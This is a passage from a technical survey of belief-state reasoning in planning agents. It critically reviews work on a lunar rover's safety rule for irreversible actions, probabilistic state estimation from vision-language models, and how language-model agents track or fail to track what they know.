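Under the loose rule, a false inventory entry caused the harm in only 12 of the 2,033 trials with a harmful action. In 1,405, nobody had ever checked the precondition, and in the other 616 a measurement had been inconclusive. In the full simulation, the planner or the test itself proposed an irreversible action with an unknown precondition 23 times under AKR, and the rover held back every time. Under the loose rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were harmful.

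AKR was slow at routine deliveries, taking a median of 1,201 seconds, compared with about 470 for procedures that engineers had written in advance. These times exclude planning, because the clock stopped while the language model ran. Planning would have added 744 seconds to a typical AKR run.

### What the rover still takes on trust

The safety proof holds only if the surveyed facts are true, actions change only what their descriptions list, and conclusive measurements are correct. An agent with an ordinary belief state depends on the same kinds of knowledge: a list of variables, a model of what actions do, a model of what its sensors report, and an initial set of states that contains the true one.

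In six of the sixteen missions, the list of variables and the action model leave out the cause of the fault. For example, a closed shutter makes a unit overheat, so its breaker trips again 30 seconds after a reset. The reset fails each time even though all its listed preconditions are true. Nothing in the action model would lead a planner to open the shutter. The language model could suggest opening it because its input also included text descriptions of faults, and AKR completed all 18 ordinary runs of these missions. The procedures written in advance completed none until engineers revised them. The safety proof still holds in these missions, but the proof that the rover will eventually finish or stop for a good reason does not.

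Sensor errors were rare in the full simulation, at 0.72% of readings. Huang and colleagues added errors to the simple version and found no harmful actions at error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four at 10%. These errors were independent of each other. Repeated errors, such as those from a shadow that keeps misleading the same camera, could cause more harm, and Huang and colleagues list them as future work.

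The model also classifies actions as reversible or irreversible, based on what they do when they succeed. Picking up an item counts as reversible because the rover can put it back, but the rover sometimes dropped items, and it cannot pick them up from the ground. Five AKR runs failed because of this. The strict rule would not have prevented these failures, since a grasp can fail even when all its preconditions are true.

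### When the true state is missing

In one mission, the inventory places a spare in a depot slot that really contains a broken module. Suppose a simpler rover used its records as a belief state, {s₁, s₂}:

- s₁: the spare is in the depot slot, and a nearby shelf is empty.
- s₂: the spare is on the shelf, and the slot is empty.

The truth is s₃: the broken module is in the slot, the shelf is empty, and the spare is somewhere else.

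A camera shows that the slot is full and the shelf is empty, which rules out s₂ and leaves {s₁}. The rover is now certain that the spare is in the slot, but its belief is still false.

If the rover reads the serial number on the module, it rules out s₁ as well, and the belief state is empty. A program has to check for this case explicitly. An empty set contains no state in which a statement could be false, so by the usual definitions the rover would know that it had reached its goal, and every action would be applicable.

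Replanning from {s₁} repeats the error, and an empty set leaves no state to plan from. Progression and intersection start from the states already in the set, so they can't restore s₃. The belief can become correct again only if an action leads from s₁ and s₃ to the same state, as when a lost robot moves toward a wall and ends up in the same place from either of two starting positions.

To recover, the rover has to revise its initial set of possible states. It can add s₃ to the set and repeat the updates for every action and observation since. This requires its history, which an agent with a correct belief state could safely discard. SDR keeps such a history, but it treats its formula for the initial states as true, so it would also need a rule for choosing which part of the formula to drop.

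Methods of *belief revision* supply such a rule. One approach ranks states by plausibility. The rover puts s₁ and s₂ in the top rank and s₃ below them, and it updates all three after every action. It plans for the most plausible states that fit its observations. When the serial number rules out s₁ and s₂, the rover makes a new plan for s₃.

Probabilities can serve the same purpose. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ start at 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the camera image raises s₁ to about 0.98 and s₃ to about 0.02. The serial number then raises s₃ to 1. But if s₃ starts at 0, Bayes' rule can never raise it.

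Neither method helps while the wrong state still fits the observations. After the camera image, nothing contradicts s₁, so the rover has no reason to revise its belief. It has to look for evidence that could prove the belief wrong before it does anything irreversible. AKR has the same limitation, because its rule forces the rover to check before a handover only if the record doesn't already contain a false "known" fact. If the model has no variable for where the spare really is, no ranking of its states will include the true one, and someone has to change the model.

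### Knowing every consequence

Defining knowledge as truth in every possible state also makes the agent a perfect reasoner. If p is true in all the states and q follows from p, q is true in all of them too, so the agent knows q. It also knows every logical truth. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. Hintikka raised it in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), an early and influential book on the logic of knowledge.

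In Mastermind, for instance, the answers to a few guesses may leave only one possible row of pegs. The player's belief state then contains a single state, so by definition she knows the row, although she may need an hour to work it out.

The omniscience assumption that Boutilier, Dean and Hanks attribute to classical planning differs from logical omniscience because it concerns facts about the world, not inference. Someone holding a scrambled Rubik's cube can know its exact state and the effect of every turn, and still not know whether it can be solved in 15 turns. She meets the omniscience assumption but isn't logically omniscient. The vacuum robot in its dark second square lacks facts but, on the standard definition, knows everything that follows from the facts it has.

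*Reasoning About Knowledge* sets out a standard reply, which distinguishes implicit from explicit knowledge. An agent knows p implicitly if p is true in every state it considers possible. It knows p explicitly if it is also aware of p. "Aware" can mean that the agent has thought of p, or that it can work p out in the time available. The Mastermind player knows the row implicitly but not yet explicitly. The definition of a belief state stays the same, but the set now represents the information the agent has, including conclusions it hasn't drawn. The modeller still has to specify what the agent is aware of.

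Drawing conclusions from observations takes a planner computing time. In AKR's record, an observation settles only the facts that the sensor reports, with no further inference. The rover may therefore check something it could have inferred, which wastes time but is safe.

### Possible states from a camera image

A household robot may have only a picture of the room, without a survey or an inventory. *Vision-language models*, which answer written questions about images, can turn the picture into facts such as "the fridge is open". The usual method is to accept the most likely answer to each question and plan as if all the answers were true.

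Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, use the probabilities behind the answers instead. Their system, RoVLaP, queries the model about one fact at a time and compares the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false". If the model's most likely answer is that the fact can't be determined, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. RoVLaP multiplies the probabilities to score whole states, removes the states that break known constraints, and collects the most likely remaining ones until their total probability reaches a threshold θ. A conformant planner then searches for a plan that works from every state in the collection.

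*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) studies this construction in more detail. One of its examples has three facts with probabilities 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose these are "the milk is on the top shelf", "the milk is on the bottom shelf" and "the fridge is open". The constraint is that the milk is on exactly one shelf.

| Milk | Fridge | Product | After applying the constraint |
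|---|---|---|---|
| bottom shelf | open | 0.378 | 0.70 |
| top shelf | open | 0.108 | 0.20 |
| bottom shelf | closed | 0.042 | 0.08 |
| top shelf | closed | 0.012 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.54, because the other 0.46 belongs to impossible states in which the milk is on both shelves or neither. Dividing each product by 0.54 gives the last column. With θ = 0.8, the belief state contains the first two rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.9.

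Listing every state would take too long with many facts, so the algorithm starts from the most likely combination of answers and changes one fact at a time, always continuing from the most likely combination it has not yet processed. It also has to pass through impossible states. For example, to get from the first row to the second, it must first place the milk on "both shelves" or "neither". Changing a fact away from its more likely value can never raise the product, so the algorithm finds the states in order of probability and can stop once it reaches θ.

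For many problems, a standard planning program can derive the constraints from the description of the actions. The exact number of valid states can be hard to compute. If the algorithm uses too large a number, it underestimates each probability and may collect more states than it needs, but never too few.

The threshold applies to the probabilities the system computes, not to how often the set contains the true state. Azran and Keren measured that frequency on simulated scenes, using GPT-4.1 as the vision-language model.

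| Scene | Best single guess is true | Set contains the true state, θ = 0.9 | Average size | Set contains the true state, θ = 0.99 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked blocks | 79% | 93% | 4 | 98% | 19 |
| Groceries on tables | 28% | 78% | 27 | 96% | 248 |
| Household with hidden objects | 52% | 86% | 1,039 | 94% | 14,548 |

A set is much more likely than a single guess to contain the true state, but at θ = 0.9 it still misses that state in more than a fifth of the groceries scenes. The robot is then in the same position as the rover that believed {s₁, s₂}. A weaker vision-language model can miss far more often. With Gemma 4 E2B at the same θ, the set contained the true arrangement of blocks only 44% of the time.

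Azran and colleagues prove that the set contains the true state if the errors in the probabilities of all the facts add up to less than θ. With 30 facts and θ = 0.9, the system would have to give the correct values an average probability of more than 0.97 to meet this condition. The set often contains the true state even when the condition isn't met.

### Whether the sets lead to better plans

A larger set is more likely to contain the truth, but finding one plan that works for all of it is harder. So in their planning tests, Azran and Keren look for the largest set for which the planner can find a plan. This approach succeeded on 80.0% of the groceries problems, compared with 70.7% for planning from the best single guess. On the blocks problems, the rates were 32.6% and 16.7%.

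The gain depended on the full set of constraints, but they were not enough on their own. With a weaker set, the success rates fell to 73.2% and 16.2%. Another method had the full set but left every doubtful fact open, and it reached only 73.3% and 16.8%.

The blocks results are hard to reconcile with the table. The best guess was true in 79% of the scenes, and planning from the true state always worked. Planning from the best guess should therefore have succeeded at least 79% of the time, unless the two experiments used different scenes. This makes the comparison between methods more informative than the success rates.

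RoVLaP also acts and then observes again. In one household task, the robot must put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl is hidden in a closed cabinet. A planner that uses only its single best guess sends the robot straight to the bowl. RoVLaP also plans for states in which the bowl is in the cabinet, so the robot opens the cabinet first, which works wherever the bowl is.

After each action, RoVLaP uses the new image to update its earlier probabilities. If two images each give a fact a probability of 0.8, the combined value is about 0.94. As with the echo in the tiger problem, this value is too high if the same glare affected both images. The robot replans if the states it planned for become too unlikely, if the next action may be unsafe in one of the likely states, or if the plan ends without reaching the goal.

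| Difficulty | Language model writes the plan | Plan from the best single guess | RoVLaP | Planner calls, best guess | Planner calls, RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 10.3 | 1.9 |

The differences in success are large, but the percentages are consistent with samples of only about 15, 14 and 9 trials. Azran and colleagues also excluded, for every method, the types of task on which the conformant planner hung. This keeps the comparison fair, but a robot that relied on this planner would have got stuck on those tasks. RoVLaP doesn't plan to gather information either. It benefits from what the robot happens to see, but it would never send the robot just to check whether something was there.

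### A planner used only for training

Keeping a belief state up to date and planning from it takes time while the robot is working. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026) do both in advance. Their planner solves many problems in a simulator, and a neural network learns to imitate the planner, a process called *distilling*. The finished robot uses only the network, which chooses actions based on the robot's past observations and actions.

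The planner chooses tasks, such as searching a room, and the movements that carry them out. It can also follow rules about the robot's knowledge. For instance, a robot helping someone get ready to go out must be confident that the person has everything they need before they leave.

The planner can't predict what the robot will observe, so it assumes an observation and replans if the assumption turns out to be wrong. Christoffersen and colleagues take the most likely state and assume the observation it would produce. Assuming the most likely observation instead would not work for a search, because looking in any one place will most likely find nothing, and the planner would never predict finding the object.

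They prove that such a search ends if the object stays still, the sensor makes no errors, and every plan covers enough new ground. Suppose each plan searches places not yet ruled out whose initial probabilities total at least δ. Each failed plan then rules out at least δ of the initial probability, so at most 1/δ plans can fail, or ten if δ is 0.1. The proof also assumes the object is somewhere the initial belief allows.

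The network tends to continue its current task because the planner did so at most moments. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore give extra weight in training to the moments when the planner changed tasks. They also run the network during training. If it succeeds in a run not much longer than the planner's, they add that run to the training data. Otherwise, they add the planner's solution.

Scavenger, the test environment, is a simulated search with irreversible actions, in which the robot has to gather information before it can succeed. The network succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with at most 5% for a network that learned by trial and error from rewards. It also succeeded more than 60% of the time with vague commands it had not seen in training, and more than 75% of the time on floor plans with more rooms.

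AKR checks every irreversible action against an explicit record. The distilled network has only learned to wait for the information it needs. It usually waits, but it has no belief state that can be inspected before it acts. What it has learned still depends on the planner's assumptions about objects, actions and sensors. If those assumptions are wrong, an empty set of possible states can't reveal the mistake, because the network doesn't keep such a set.

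## Language models that plan from partial observations

Most agents built on language models also act without an inspectable belief state. At each step, a program sends the model the task and a log of the agent's past actions and observations. The model outputs one or more actions, and the program carries them out and adds the results to the log.

A complete log contains all the evidence, so someone who knows how the world works can compute the belief state from it. But the model has to redo this work at every step, and it may respond differently to two logs that lead to the same belief, such as "left, right, left, left" and "left, left" in the tiger problem, because their text differs. The log also keeps growing. When it no longer fits in the model's input, the program has to drop or shorten the oldest entries, and the agent loses that evidence.

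### Guessing the map or exploring it

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planning from such a log. (This is a different group from the designers of the lunar rover.) An *aggressive* agent assumes a value for every missing fact, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action. A *conservative* agent relies only on the task description and what it has seen. It usually can't plan as far as the goal, so it plans a short way, for example into an unexplored room, and then extends the plan.

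In the first test domain, *Coin Collector*, nine rooms lie on a grid. The agent knows which room it is in and which room contains a coin, but not how the rooms connect. In some runs, the aggressive agent also receives ten statistics, for example that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of the problems. The second domain is a simplified version of *ALFWorld*, a household simulation. The agent has to move an object, such as a pair of slippers, to a particular cabinet in a five-room home. It doesn't know how the rooms connect or where anything is, so it can only guess from common sense.

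Each strategy came in two forms. A *planner* writes the actions itself. A *formalizer* describes the problem in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and a classical planner then finds the actions. The three language models were DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each tried 100 problems per domain, except that Gemini tried only ten in ALFWorld. The table gives the planners' average number of failed attempts and model calls.

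| | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector, conservative | 0.03 failures, 4.23 calls | 0.09 failures, 4.43 calls | 0.00 failures, 4.45 calls |
| Coin Collector, aggressive | 3.10 failures, 4.09 calls | 2.69 failures, 3.68 calls | 2.61 failures, 3.61 calls |
| Coin Collector, aggressive with statistics | 1.47 failures, 2.47 calls | 1.51 failures, 2.51 calls | 1.62 failures, 2.62 calls |
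| ALFWorld, conservative | 1.33 failures, 5.69 calls | 1.5 failures, 4.7 calls | 0.14 failures, 5.89 calls |
| ALFWorld, aggressive | 2.83 failures, 3.81 calls | 4.0 failures, 5.0 calls | 2.67 failures, 3.67 calls |

Every planner solved at least 98% of its problems, so the strategies differ mainly in how many calls they made. In Coin Collector, guessing without statistics saved 3% to 19% of the calls and caused about three failures per problem, while guessing with statistics saved just over 40%. However, the conservative agents never received the statistics. An agent that used them only to choose which room to explore first might also have saved calls, and Huang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

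A mixed strategy, which starts aggressive and turns conservative after a set number of failures, fell between the two. With statistics, the mixed planners averaged about one failure and just under three calls.

The formalizers were less reliable. In Coin Collector, DeepSeek and Gemini solved nearly everything, but Qwen solved about three quarters because it often wrote unusable PDDL. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek solved 75% with the aggressive strategy and 63% with the conservative one, while Qwen solved 26% and 30% respectively. Both models' conservative formalizers failed more often there than their aggressive ones and used two to three times as many calls.

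### The two strategies as belief states

In Coin Collector, the initial belief state contains every map that fits what the agent knows. The aggressive agent picks one map and plans as if it were true, as SDR does with its assumed state. The conservative agent makes only moves it knows are possible, which is the standard applicability rule. Neither agent plans over the whole set of maps.

The aggressive agent also lacks two of SDR's safeguards. It tries each move without first checking the precondition against every possible state, and it may assume a state that contradicts its own log. Huang and colleagues sorted the formalizers' failures in Coin Collector by cause, and each cause except the last corresponds to a different mistake with a belief state.

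| Cause of failure | In belief-state terms | Gemini, aggressive | Gemini, aggressive with statistics | DeepSeek, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on a connection it had not seen | the assumed state was possible but false | 2.38 | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| Contradicted something it knew | the assumed state was no longer possible | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Had the wrong location for itself | an error in progression | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.52 |
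| Produced no usable plan | none | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The aggressive agents were also slow to notice wrong assumptions. In 809 of 3,953 rounds of planning, a move succeeded but led to a different room from the one in the plan. The program kept following the plan, and 805 of those rounds ended in a rejected action. An agent that updated its belief state after every move would have discovered the mistake at once.

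A failed attempt in Coin Collector does no harm, because a rejected move leaves the agent where it was. Huang and colleagues recommend the conservative strategy where mistakes have serious consequences or can't be undone, as in a laboratory, but they did not test it in such settings. Under their advice, the agent applies the same level of caution to every action, while the lunar rover's rule sets separate levels for reversible and irreversible actions.

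### When 83% becomes a fact

Huang and colleagues also examined how aggressive formalizers use the statistics by counting how often their PDDL files contained connections that the statistics mentioned but the agent had never seen. These connections appeared more often when the models received the statistics, and likely connections appeared far more often than unlikely ones. The researchers conclude that language models treat stated probabilities almost as facts.

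These counts are inconclusive because an ordinary PDDL file can only include or omit a connection, and can't record a percentage for it. An agent that has to choose a single map would reasonably include the connections at 83% and omit those at 16%, so a model that interpreted the percentages correctly could write the same file.

The file omits the risk of relying on several assumptions at once. If a plan needs three connections, each with an independent 83% chance of existing, there is only a 57% chance that all three exist. The classical planner can't account for this because the file lists all three as certain.

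Gemini's contradictions are better evidence of over-reliance. They rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem when it was given statistics, while the other two models showed no such rise. With statistics, Gemini sometimes put a likely connection back into the file after seeing that the connection was missing, though a conclusive observation should override a prior of 83%. The statistics were all accurate because Huang and colleagues computed them from the test problems, so the study doesn't measure how much harm false statistics would do.

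### A belief state outside the language model

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that language-model agents lack a sufficient statistic of their history, which a belief provides in a POMDP. They add one through a separate program, the engine, that stores a probability for every state. The engine's designer supplies the initial belief, the effects of each action and the accuracy of each sensor.

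After each action and observation, the engine performs the usual POMDP update. This includes a progression step, without which the beliefs would be wrong whenever an action can change the state. The engine then writes the new probabilities into a prompt, together with the available actions and their rewards. The language model chooses an action from this prompt alone, without access to the log or any memory of earlier calls.

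The theorems concern records of an agent's history that meet four conditions:

- The agent can update the record using only its latest action and observation.
- Histories with the same record give the same probabilities for the current state and the next observation.
- The record is a probability distribution over states.
- The agent's choice of action depends only on the record.

Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the exact belief meets the first three conditions and that it can be recovered from any record that meets the first two. They also prove the standard result that planning from beliefs can do as well as planning from full histories. Combining the engine with a language model therefore gives a valid policy over beliefs if the engine's model of the world is correct.

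A valid policy may still be a bad one. For example, a language model that always opened the left-hand door would meet all four conditions. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that their theorem doesn't make the language model's choices optimal, but elsewhere they write that the combined system inherits the optimality guarantees of POMDP theory.

Their abstract describes tests against six other methods, ten variations of the engine and a second language model. The results cover only two of those methods, three variations and one model, GPT-4o. One comparison agent sees only the latest observation, and the other keeps its own summary in words. The test problems were the tiger problem and a simulated network of six computers, each either vulnerable or secure. In the network, an agent can scan a computer with an unreliable sensor or try to break into it.

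| | Latest observation only | Own summary in words | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: successful episodes | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Tiger: average reward | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| Tiger: average number of times it chose to listen | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Network: average reward | −5.40 | 7.87 | −2.80 |
| Network: machines broken into | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.53 |

The engine did best in the tiger problem, but the gain is uncertain. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that the 95% confidence interval for its reward excludes zero, but the interval they print, −4.41 to 8.24, includes it. When they ran the same configuration for another 25 episodes, it succeeded in 21, with an average reward of −9.23. In the network, the differences in reward were too small to distinguish the three agents.

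They also checked whether each agent behaved the same way after different histories that lead to the same belief. In the network, the agent with a summary in words was less consistent than the agent with the engine. The agent that saw only the latest scan was the most consistent, so consistency alone does not indicate good planning. The tiger runs produced no suitable pairs of histories to compare.

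### A missing summary or a missing model of the world

An agent may also plan badly because it doesn't know how the world works, and the tiger results fit this explanation better. Both comparison agents opened a door after hearing a single sound, when there was almost no history to summarize, so a better summary could not have helped. Their prompts included the rewards but not the sensor's accuracy of 85%. An agent that believed the sensor was always right would be correct to open a door after one sound.

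The engine had the sensor's 85% accuracy built in and used it to compute the probability it passed to the language model. The prompt also included an instruction to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward, so the language model only had to compare expected rewards. The best action by that rule is to listen after one sound and to open a door after two matching sounds. Because the experiment supplied a summary and knowledge of the sensor together, it can't show which of them helped. A fairer test would give every agent the sensor's accuracy.

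A complete log is a sufficient summary, so the claim that such a summary is missing is false if taken literally. Updating the log requires only the old log and the new entry, so it meets the first two conditions. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that it fails the first because it gets longer at every step, but the same rule for adding an entry works for a log of any length. However, a log is not compact, and turning it into probabilities requires a model of the world and reliable calculation.

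Language models can miscalculate even when the world is simple. In Coin Collector, DeepSeek as a conservative planner read the log and averaged 0.03 failures per problem. As a conservative formalizer, it also had a file describing the current state, and it averaged 1.59. Nearly all of these failures came from a wrong location in the file, typically because the model had copied the starting room instead of updating it. Here the explicit summary made the agent worse because the language model maintained it badly. The engine avoids this kind of error by updating the state in ordinary code.

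Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied how such errors change as tasks get larger. Their agent keeps a structured description of the current state, which is a single estimate rather than a set of possible states. They use "world model" to mean this estimate, not knowledge of what actions do. At every step, one call to the language model uses the description to choose an action, and another revises the description. A third call checks the action but can't change it.

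The agent moved objects between containers, found its way through locked rooms, or ran chains of software tools, while a simulator recorded the true state. In the object task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, always succeeded with five things to track and never with 20 or more. Song and Cai then examined failed runs near this limit in all three tasks, with both Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In 71% to 78% of the runs where they could time both failures, the description stopped matching the true state before the agent first tried an impossible action, typically two steps earlier. The reverse order occurred in at most 3% of runs.

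The limit in the object task was about 14 for Haiku, 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B, the last three from 2024. Song and Cai claim that stronger models reach the limit later, but GPT-4o mini got further than the larger GPT-4o. They also compare the sudden drop in success to water boiling and contrast it with a gradual build-up of errors, but such a build-up can look sudden too. Over 40 steps, an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step succeeds in 67% of runs, while one with a 5% chance succeeds in only 13%.

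These results support the claim that language models become unreliable at updating a description of the state as the description grows, which is narrower than the claim about sufficient summaries. They don't rule out the rival explanation, because Song and Cai observed only the order in which the failures appeared. A description may go wrong because the model loses track of something or because it gets an action's effects wrong. Correcting the description partway through a run, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the later failure its errors cause.

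The network task shows what can happen when an exact summary comes from an incomplete model. The engine's model treats the outcome of a break-in attempt as uninformative, so a failed attempt leaves the belief unchanged. The prompt lists successful break-ins but not failed ones, and the log is hidden, so the language model has no record of the failure and may try the same machine again. An agent with a plain log could at least see that the attempt had failed.

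The experiments also barely tested the engine's ability to track a changing world. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and the released network code leaves the machines' condition unchanged after every action. Removing the progression step therefore made little difference in either task.

### Choosing what to ask

An agent that keeps good track of what it knows still has to decide what to find out. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether language models can pick a useful question. In the planning part, the model sees a goal arrangement of blocks and an incomplete description of the initial one. It has to choose the one fact that would determine the shortest plan, or answer that no question is needed. There are 46 options on average.

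In belief-state terms, asking the question is a sensing action. A correct question splits the possible initial states into two groups so that all the states in each group share the same shortest plan. If all the possible initial states already share a shortest plan, the agent doesn't need to ask, even though it doesn't know which one it is in.

Li and colleagues ask for the shortest plan. They argue that if any plan were acceptable, the agent would never need information, because the goal can be reached from every arrangement of blocks. But this shows only that each possible state has a plan, not that one plan works for all of them. If block d may be on block b or block c, "take d off b" is not applicable in the belief state, and the agent may have to look before it can carry out even a long plan.

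The models did poorly compared with a simple search program that looked ten levels deep. The program chose a correct question in 94% of the problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 47%, o1-preview in 42%, GPT-4o in 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8%. When asked to reason step by step, Claude rose to 34% and GPT-4o fell to 16%. The models also tended not to choose "not sure" when it was an option.

Li and colleagues separated choosing a question from planning by supplying the missing fact and keeping only the problems for which the model could then find a valid plan. On these problems, Gemini's score rose to 54% and GPT-4o's to 33%, so being able to plan with full information helped but was not enough. They ran the experiments between June 2024 and March 2025, before the models in the commitment study existed, so the scores may be a poor guide to how current models perform.

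### Beliefs inside the network

A language model without an explicit belief state might still represent one internally. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, looked for such representations in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to predict sequences of symbols produced by a process with a few hidden states. The networks received only the symbols, but the researchers knew the process and could compute the exact belief after each sequence. They found that a linear function of the network's internal activity closely reproduced this belief. It also distinguished between beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

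Training on prediction alone can lead a network to track a probabilistic belief state. This weakens the argument that a text predictor must lack one, but the networks' setting was very different from that of an agent in an unfamiliar house. Each network had learned a single process from a large amount of data, so it had a model of its world, which the agents in the tiger problem lacked. It also took no actions, so it never had to predict their effects or choose what to observe.

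Decoding a belief shows that the network contains the information, not that it uses the information to choose actions. DeepSeek's log also contained the model's location, but the model still wrote the wrong room into its file. To show that an agent uses a decoded belief to plan, researchers would have to alter the belief inside the agent's network and check whether the agent then chose actions that suited the altered belief.
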